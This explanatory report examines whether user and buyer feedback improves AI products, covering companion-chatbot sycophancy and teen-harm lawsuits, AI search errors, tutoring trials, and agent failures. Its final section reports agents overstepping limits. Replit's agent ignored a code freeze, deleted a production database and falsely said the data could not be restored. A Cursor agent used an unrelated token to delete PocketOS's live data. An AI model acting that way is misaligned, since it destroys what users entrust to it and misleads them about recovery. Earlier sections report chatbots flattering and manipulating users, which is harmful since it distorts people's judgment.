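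The experiment used simulated people and old models, so it can't show how often this happens in real products, but it does explain how a vendor could find nothing wrong. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 people and it manipulates 20 of them. The other 980 have no complaint, and the 20 may give it the highest ratings. Reviews and warnings from other customers wouldn't help much either, because most of them would have used a well-behaved product.

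Attachment also makes switching harder. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service and others grieved as if it had died, according to research that Lai describes. Someone who thinks of a companion as an individual can't replace it with a better product the way a programmer can take code to a rival's assistant.

A fault lowers a companion app's ratings only if users dislike it. Therapy products have similar weaknesses, but their makers can at least test them against a clinical goal.

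| Condition | A tone or feature that users dislike | Dependence or delusion that feels good |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Strong: users notice within minutes | Weak: the harm builds slowly and can feel like a benefit |
| Attributability | Strong: everyone sees the change after an update | Partial: transcripts survive, but illness and loneliness have other causes |
| Repeat use | Partial: people return daily, but attachment makes switching costly | Partial, for the same reason |
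| Bounded damage | Strong: the vendor can undo the change | Weak: a crisis can end in death |
| Competent evaluators | Strong: users know what they dislike | Weak: users may prefer output that harms them |

### Lawsuits and limits on minors

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.ai chatbot. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product that could be defective, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the app had caused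 the death.

Two governments acted while the case was under way. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The inquiry can't itself impose fines, but the FTC is asking for figures that customers never see.

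California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. The reminders may do little about flattery. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable advice distorted people's judgment just as much when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a person had.

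In late October 2025, Character.ai announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company was withdrawing its main product from customers who were still using it, so buyer feedback can't explain the decision.

The dates suggest how quickly vendors respond to each kind of pressure:

| Pressure | Product change that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
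| Users mock the GPT-4o update, from about 25 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw it on 28 April | 3 days |
| Users protest at the loss of GPT-4o, from 7 August 2025 | Every paying user has it back by 12 August | 5 days |
| The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sue OpenAI on 26 August 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls on 29 September | About 5 weeks |
| Garcia sues in October 2024 | Character.ai ends open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 | 13 months |
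| Florida sues OpenAI in June 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens in August | About 2 months |

Users got results much faster than plaintiffs did, although Character.ai made smaller safety changes soon after Garcia sued. The users' demand was also easier to meet, because OpenAI could restore an old model, while protecting minors meant building new products or losing customers. The order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the later changes, since newspapers and legislators were pressing the companies at the same time.

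The direction of the changes matters more than their speed. Users pushed OpenAI in both directions, pressing it to remove a sycophantic update in April and to restore a sycophantic model in August. All three lawsuits pushed towards more protection, but they came after people had been harmed. Character.ai's limit on minors took effect 21 months after Setzer's death.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves and others. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young people and wants rules that apply to every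 AI company.

Eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection law, arguing that it called ChatGPT safe when it was not. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. If the states can prove their claim, the suits will address a cause of weak buyer feedback, because parents can't avoid a dangerous product that its maker describes as safe.

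Safeguards for teenagers would not help adults, who were the participants in the experiments on flattery and farewells. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to test models for sycophancy before release. Adults may reasonably object to a regulator deciding how warm their chatbot should be. Requiring vendors only to run the tests and publish the scores would leave that choice to them. It might also have revealed the sycophancy of the April 2025 update before people began mocking it.

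## Do ridiculed mistakes make AI search answers more accurate?

Companion app users may like a chatbot that harms them, whereas search engine users mostly want correct answers. But people usually search because they don't know the answer, so they can easily miss a wrong one.

Few mistakes in AI search answers are absurd enough to be ridiculed. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and people who had never asked about pizza shared the answer as a joke. In spring 2026, the same feature said that NASA's Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that error by comparing the answer with the pages it cited, which said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. An ordinary reader would have had no reason to doubt that answer, or one with a wrong date,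 a wrong dose or a quotation attributed to the wrong politician.

### Glue on pizza

Google announced in May 2024 that everyone in the US would get AI Overviews, which are summaries written by its Gemini model that appear above the usual links. Users soon posted many strange examples on social media, including one that recommended eating rocks. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the advice came from jokes in decade-old comments.

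Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month, gives the company's explanation. Almost no serious website discusses how many rocks a person should eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview faithfully relied on it. Google called such a gap a "data void". The glue came from a discussion forum. The company made more than a dozen changes, including these:

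- It got better at detecting nonsensical questions and stopped showing overviews for them.
- It limited the use of satire, and of posts by ordinary users where these could mislead.
- It restricted overviews for kinds of question where they had not proved helpful, and added further limits for health.

Ridicule therefore had an effect within days. Before the launch, Google tried to provoke bad answers, checked answers to typical questions and tested the feature on some real searches, but the public found faults that these tests had missed.

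Fixing the faults helped few people directly, though. Google said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread. It also found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so an ordinary error such as a wrong date doesn't violate them.

The glue mistake also recurred in June 2024, when a developer searched for how much glue to add to pizza and got an overview that drew on news stories about the original mistake. 9to5Google found soon afterwards that Google had apparently turned off overviews for that question and similar ones.

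### A thousand wrong answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search engine gives 10,000 answers and 1,000 are wrong, 10 of them absurd and 990 plausible. Users report the absurd answers and the company fixes them all. Accuracy rises only from 90.0 to 90.1 per cent, because the 990 plausible errors remain. The public might reasonably think the product has become much more reliable, because the mistakes people laughed at are gone.

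Google says it looks for patterns and doesn't just fix individual queries, so ridicule of absurd answers could also lead it to correct plausible errors. If the absurd answers came from relying on forum posts, and this also caused 200 of the plausible errors, fixing it would leave 790 wrong answers and raise accuracy to 92.1 per cent. How much ridicule improves accuracy therefore depends on how often absurd and plausible errors have the same cause.

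Some evidence supports this reply. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that social media, forums and video sites supplied 14 per cent of the sources in overviews, compared with 50 per cent of the links on the first page of results. That fits the restriction Google announced after the pizza episode, but the study has no figures from before the restriction. A model can also misread a good source, and in the study the quality of an overview's sources was only weakly related to how faithfully it reported them.

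### What tests have found since

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports results from 4,326 searches. The overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

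The share of wrong answers thus fell by about two fifths in four months, far more than fixing a few notorious answers could achieve. The most likely cause is the new model, which removed errors whether or not users had noticed them.

But the answers also became harder to check over the same period. The share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37 to 56 per cent. This may be because developers compete on tests such as SimpleQA, which score only the answer, not the links.

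Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people really search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores stay within about 3 per cent on a corrected version that Google made. A more serious weakness is that Oumi checked each overview against only the passages it linked to, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the page. Oumi found support for 67 per cent of individual claims, while Xu and colleagues, who read the full pages, found support for 89 per cent of 98,020 claims.

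The other 11 per cent were mostly claims that no cited page mentioned. Cited pages contradicted 2.7 per cent of all claims. Some support was probably in social media posts and videos that the researchers couldn't check, and on the most generous assumption the 11 per cent would fall to about 5. An unsupported claim may also be true, but 58 per cent of the overviews contained at least one claim that failed the check.

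The results look worse for long, complicated questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 57 per cent of the statements citing them. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, for example, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of its sources.

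News organisations ran the largest test of chatbots' answers about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports the results for four chatbots. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions, asking each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

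| Chatbot | Answers with a significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45 per cent of answers had a significant problem, though not necessarily a false claim. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, and 20 per cent of answers had significant problems with accuracy. The broadcasters may have marked strictly because they compete with chatbots for audiences. The models tested are also now well out of date.

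Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Readers can't tell from a death toll alone whether it is a week old.

The BBC rated 51 per cent of answers as having significant problems in its first study, published in February 2025, and 37 per cent in its second. Between the two studies, the share of questions the chatbots refused to answer fell from 3 to 0.5 per cent. Users notice a refusal immediately but may never notice a wrong answer, so complaints alone would push vendors towards answering everything.

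More recent tests have had mixed results. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published corrections.

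### Who opens the sources?

A user who wants to catch a plausible error in an AI summary has to open its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits and a source inside the summary on 1 per cent. They clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

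People may ask different questions when they get a summary, which could explain part of the gap in clicks. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent, and users reported no greater satisfaction. Chatbot users may check answers more often. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, though people tend to overstate such habits.

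If 1 per cent of readers open a source, ten of every 1,000 people who read the same wrong answer will do so. If half of those ten spot the mistake, Google could hear about it from five people. This feedback should work for popular questions, but it won't work for a question that only three people ask in a year. Google said the errors of May 2024 mostly came from uncommon queries.

Some answers also cite no source that readers could use to check them. Agnoli and colleagues found this in 18 per cent of overviews on their high-risk health questions, compared with 6 per cent on low-risk ones.

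People who do discover an error may blame the news source rather than the AI vendor. In a BBC survey, 42 per cent of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Publishers therefore have a strong reason to look for mistakes, but the AI vendor bears only part of the consequences of making them.

### Journalists and the people in the answers

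Journalists caught errors that searchers had apparently accepted. For *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), the Guardian showed Google's AI overviews to medical experts, who called the advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods "really dangerous". Google disputed the findings and complained that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*.

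Google nevertheless removed AI Overviews for at least two questions about the normal range of liver tests. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, the Guardian had objected that the ranges given didn't account for a patient's age or sex. Variations on the same questions could still produce an overview. A newspaper can evidently get an error that looks plausible removed, but it has to find the error first, and Google may then fix little more than the examples in the article.

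Businesses and individuals also have a reason to check search results about themselves. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that former clients said they had seen on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company tried Google's correction tools without success and sued Google for defamation in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counts at least six US defamation suits over AI in two years.

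The customers acted sensibly on what they read and had no complaint about Google. Wolf River lost the sales and found out why only because some customers explained. People who read the overview before ever contacting the company would have called another installer.

Other plaintiffs have made some progress:

- The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued after an overview falsely identified him as a sex offender and, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), cost him a concert. The false summary no longer appears.
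- A judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.
- A Munich court ruled against Google over overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the ruling, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

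The Munich case could matter most. Search engines have usually had some protection from defamation claims because they send users to pages that other people wrote. ASIS International reports that Google left the false statements up after the publishers sent a formal demand to stop, so a ruling that Google is legally responsible for its summaries would give it a reason to act on such demands. But defamation law protects only reputations, so nobody could use it to sue over an overview that gets the date of a battle or the boiling point of a solvent wrong.

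### Can users go elsewhere?

Someone who dislikes AI Overviews can't cancel them, because they come free with Google's search engine and appear by default. Xu and colleagues point out that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote the answer. A user can scroll past the summary, but Google still gets the visit and can show advertisements. To punish Google for a bad overview, the user would have to give up a search engine that may otherwise work well.

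The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google, arguing that its AI Overviews took their traffic in breach of antitrust law. Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, reports that neither made a convincing case that Google was exploiting its monopoly in search. According to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, the judge noted that their claims rested on an expectation, not an agreement with Google. The suits concerned lost revenue, but falling traffic could also make the overviews less accurate, because it leaves publishers with less money for the reporting that overviews summarise and for checking what the overviews say.

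Optimists can fairly point out that people can switch in seconds to ChatGPT or Perplexity, which answer the same questions. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The NPR test suggests that products people choose can be better than the summaries they get by default, although chatbots may also do better because they use more computing power on each answer.

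More choice improves accuracy only if users can tell which product is more accurate. In the EBU and BBC test, Gemini had significant problems more than twice as often as Perplexity, but finding that out took journalists in 18 countries. Users can't judge accuracy by price either. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found that paid chatbots gave more answers that were confidently wrong than the free versions did.

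| Condition | Absurd answer | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Strong: anyone can see the mistake | Weak: few people open the sources |
| Attributability | Strong: the company can check its records, though people also share fake screenshots | Partial: readers may blame the publisher it cites |
| Repeat use | Partial: people search daily, but the summary comes with the search engine | Partial, for the same reason |
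| Bounded damage | Strong: few people would follow the advice | Partial: most errors are trivial, but a wrong dose or a false accusation can do lasting harm |
| Competent evaluators | Strong: common sense is enough | Weak: people search for what they don't know |

Regular independent audits would improve accuracy more than further ridicule would. Xu and colleagues needed substantial engineering work to study 40 days of overviews, partly because Google offers outsiders no easy way to collect them. They propose that Google give researchers access and publish performance targets for each subject. If rival companies had to publish comparable error rates, users could choose the more accurate product without catching the mistakes themselves.

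## Can students judge the AI tools that teach them?

Someone who searches for a fact can check the answer by opening a source. It is harder for a student to judge an AI tutor's explanation of probability, because that takes the knowledge the student is trying to acquire. For a beginner, tutoring is therefore close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it.

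A tutor can fail a student by explaining something wrongly, or by giving a correct answer that leaves the student no better at solving the next problem. Students can easily miss the second failure because finishing the homework feels much like learning.

### An experiment in Turkish maths classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers divided about fifty classes into three groups for four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on set practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

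The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. One had textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with extra instructions that students couldn't see. These gave the model the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and told it to ask for the student's own work first, give hints and never reveal the full solution.

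| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help | How students thought they did in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | No worse than the textbook group |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | Better than the textbook group |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Students overrated both tools, and a parent who saw only the practice sheets would have overrated them too.

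According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, most students simply asked GPT Base for the answer, which it got right only 51 per cent of the time. They seem to have copied its answers without reading the reasoning. Its arithmetic slips, which they should have been able to catch, hurt their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did. If students had absorbed the logical errors, they would probably have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the errors had no detectable effect there.

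The researchers also asked how many minutes of the exam students would give up to have AI help with it. Compared with the textbook group, students who had used GPT Base offered about two minutes more, and those who had used GPT Tutor offered nearly four minutes more. The GPT Tutor group evidently didn't resent the tool for withholding answers. But they had never tried GPT Base, and they couldn't open any other website during the session, whereas at home they could switch to an ordinary chatbot in seconds.

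GPT-4 was weak by today's standards, and a current model would get nearly all of these problems right. Students would see fewer errors but have even more reason to copy the answers.

### When AI tutoring works

Other trials have found clear benefits. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) found in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that college students learned significantly more in less time with a custom AI tutor than in a class where they worked on problems and got feedback from a lecturer. KQED reports that the tutor encouraged students to try each problem before revealing the answer, and that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class.

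General-purpose models can also teach well with brief instructions. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 students an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos. The students then took a test modelled on the GRE, an admissions exam for US graduate schools. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Overall, it was statistically equivalent to human tutoring, but the result for the verbal section alone was inconclusive.

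Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test they took without it. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though that gap could be due to chance.

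The benefit seemed to depend on what students asked for. Most used ChatGPT to explain things. About 9 per cent of those who used it had it do the work for them, and their essays were far better than those of students without AI. When they wrote unaided a week later, the advantage had gone. Only a handful of students did this, and they chose to, so they may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

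Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as written guidance, compulsory note-taking, and hints instead of answers. Four raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average student past about 12 per cent of their classmates. In one of the other two, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their exam results.

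Good results are therefore more likely when students have to attempt a problem before they get help, and when teachers supply the solutions or course material. GPT Tutor had both features but only matched the textbooks, so they don't guarantee good results. Alp Sungu, one of its designers, described its instructions as fairly simple in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026).

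### Do students catch a tutor's mistakes?

*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025) describes a study in which 177 people learned introductory statistics with a chatbot that researchers had programmed to make specific mistakes. Learners could consult an online textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems. On average, they had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error.

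Some learners may have noticed the chatbot's errors without reporting them, but practice scores suggest that many didn't notice them. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those whose chatbot made none. Some learners checked the chatbot only when it contradicted something they already believed, which doesn't work for people who know little about the subject.

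Warning students that an AI's answer contains mistakes helps only some of them find the mistakes. *VArsity* (2025) reports on 30 engineering students who had to find three real mistakes in ChatGPT's solution to an electrical power problem. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem independently, arrived at ChatGPT's wrong answer and didn't know how to proceed.

People are better at judging answers about material they have already mastered. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, most of the 77 primary school pupils could tell a robot's correct maths answers from its incorrect ones. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues divided 252 learners into four groups. Three got maths feedback that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the fourth got none. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners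 thought it was, and those who knew more maths were better at spotting the errors. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none, perhaps because they noticed the errors and thought harder.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in a UK trial checked 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM and found factual errors in five. Students are much better off with a tutor this accurate than with an error-prone one, but they also have less reason to check it, so they may be more likely to believe the few errors it makes.

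Vendors could still find bad practice problems by pooling students' doubts, even if individual students were often mistaken. Students in *StudentBench* could click a button to dispute the answer to a problem. On the maths section, the AI tutors whose problems experts rated higher tended to receive fewer disputes. But a vendor couldn't tell from disputes that a student had copied a correct answer and learned nothing.

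### Feeling that you have learned

Students misjudged their own learning long before AI tutors existed. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned physics students to lectures by highly rated instructors or to active classes with the same content. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. The Harvard Gazette (2019) quotes the suggestion that this could explain why student evaluations seem uncorrelated with learning.

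Not every study finds this mismatch. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that people with years of study may be better at judging their own progress. If so, market feedback on tutoring would work best for experienced students, who need the least help.

Effective AI tutoring doesn't have to feel bad to students. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a tutor that responded to mistakes with guiding questions. The tutor improved students' performance on new questions similar to the practice ones, and students found it less frustrating and believed they had learned more.

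But students' satisfaction can be a poor guide to how much they learned. In the largest of the recent trials, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, which enrolled 7,200 students. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Course evaluations and measures of engagement showed no detectable change, so a vendor that judged the tools by ratings and activity would have seen no reason to keep them.

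When the researchers asked students directly about the tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. Those who saw an improvement were probably right. But students who used GPT Tutor in Turkey also believed they had done better when they had not, so students' praise can't be used to tell the two products apart.

### Students, schools and parents want different things

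A student with an assignment due tomorrow may reasonably just want the answer. Sungu told Dolan that students tend to use standard AI tools as an "answer machine", and FutureEd notes that Anthropic has reported similar behaviour among college students. A careful vendor may lose customers to a less careful one, as with companion apps that flatter their users.

Schools and parents want students to learn, and teachers can recognise faults that students wouldn't report. One instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues rewrote a tool's instructions several times because it kept answering the discussion questions for students. Other instructors read the chat logs to see where students were struggling. But teachers also tend to worry too much about AI and dismiss its advantages, according to Knowledge at Wharton. And a school that buys an AI tutor can't stop students from using a different chatbot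 at home.

Exams taken without AI could give schools the feedback that students lack. Coursework marks would favour the wrong product. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the students who delegated their essays would have received the best marks but shown no benefit a week later.

Even results on a good exam are hard to trace to one tool. Suppose a class of 25 uses a tutor that raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and a similar class of 25 doesn't. The class with the tutor will still have the lower average about one time in seven, by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, a school would need about 175 students in each group. Two rival tutors might differ by only 0.1 standard deviations, which would take nearly 1,600 students in each group to detect. Comparing students with similar earlier grades would reduce these numbers,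 but differences between teachers would increase them.

A randomised trial can show whether a tool improved students' results. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes an independent trial that compared students given Medly, a commercial tutor for GCSE science (exams students in England take at about 16), with students who revised as usual. Few schools could run such a trial alone, and they can't judge a tool by its price instead. In *StudentBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gains as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost.

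| Condition | Homework help that a student chooses | Tutor that a school buys |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Weak: finished homework looks like success until the exam | Partial: exams show what students learned, months later |
| Attributability | Weak: teaching, effort and other tools all affect the result | Partial: a trial can isolate the tool's effect, but ordinary results can't |
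| Repeat use | Strong: students return often and can switch in seconds | Partial: schools teach new students every year, but changing systems takes work |
| Bounded damage | Partial: students can relearn a topic, but a failed exam may cost them a university place | Partial: the same harm could affect a whole year group |
| Competent evaluators | Weak: beginners can't reliably judge explanations or their own progress | Partial: teachers can judge the tutor but see few of its conversations |

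None of these trials tracked purchases, so they can't show whether any vendor has gained or lost sales because of measured learning. Schools could tie sales to learning by buying together. Li and colleagues gave some classes AI tools immediately and others a term later, so they could measure the effect without permanently denying anyone the tools. A group of schools could introduce a commercial tutor in the same way and renew the contract only if exam scores rose.

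## Do failures of AI agents in live systems teach buyers and vendors?

An AI agent connected to a company's live systems can do damage in seconds, while a weak AI tutor may slightly lower a student's exam marks months later. Agents can delete files, pay suppliers, change settings and shut down servers. Their mistakes have often taken effect before anyone reads about them, so people can't ignore them as they could bad advice.

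Everyday mistakes by AI agents in live systems should help the market discipline vendors. Customers soon notice that a payment didn't go out or a website stopped working, and computers normally log the commands responsible. Customers can then repair the damage, complain and try another product. But the worst failures are rare, can be very large and sometimes can't be undone, so most customers will decide how far to trust an agent without ever having seen such a failure.

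The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as its judgment. Software companies usually keep their production system, which holds real customers' data, separate from the development or staging copies where programmers test changes. An agent with access only to a copy can't destroy the real data.

### Replit deletes a customer's database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software executives. At the time, Replit used a single database for both development and live data, so the agent had direct access to real records. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the agent might have this access.

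After nine days of work, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran queries that returned no data, then deleted the whole database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he later recovered it himself.

Lemkin asked how anyone could use the product if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database" (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). Within 72 hours, Masad had announced separate databases for development and production, an easier way to restore data, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

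The main fix is still in place. According to *Production Databases*, a page of Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify a production database, and customers can recover one within seven days of removing it. But the agent can still affect a production database indirectly, because if it deletes a column from the development database, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user next publishes the app.

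This is good evidence for the commercial argument, since one angry customer, Lemkin, got a dangerous design changed in days without going to court or leaving Replit. In 2026, his company, SaaStr, described running its business with three people and more than 20 agents, including one built on Replit that sends marketing campaigns by itself. Investors weren't put off either. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) reports that Replit was worth three times as much in March 2026 as at its previous funding round.

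But Lemkin had a large audience, and a customer without one might have waited longer for a reply. He also got his data back, so his case can't show how customers respond to a permanent loss.

### PocketOS loses its data in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding assistant Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's flagship model. He described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

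- While working on a routine task in the staging system, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.
- It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file.
- Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data.
- The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system obeyed at once, without asking for confirmation.

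The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the recent backups too, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data two days later, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway keeps separate backups elsewhere in case of fire or hardware failure, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. PocketOS hadn't arranged these backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether they could restore his data.

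Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He had paid for the best model and given it explicit safety rules, and he argued that written instructions can't be the only protection. He also complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Railway then changed its system so that customers can undo any such deletion for 48 hours, a protection its website already gave people who deleted a volume by hand.

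Other customers also learned from the case. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, one Railway user reports adding separate backups after reading Crane's post. The post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

However, Replit had closed much the same gap nine months earlier. In both cases, an agent doing development work could reach production data and delete it without anyone's approval. Replit's failure was widely reported, but it evidently didn't lead Railway to fix its own system or Crane to check what his tokens could do. Companies seem to learn much more from their own failures than from those of other companies.

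Railway's change protects its customers from any agent and from careless people, but it doesn't make Cursor or Claude less likely to delete something on another company's servers. That would require better judgment from the agent, but the customer put the most visible pressure on Railway, the host.

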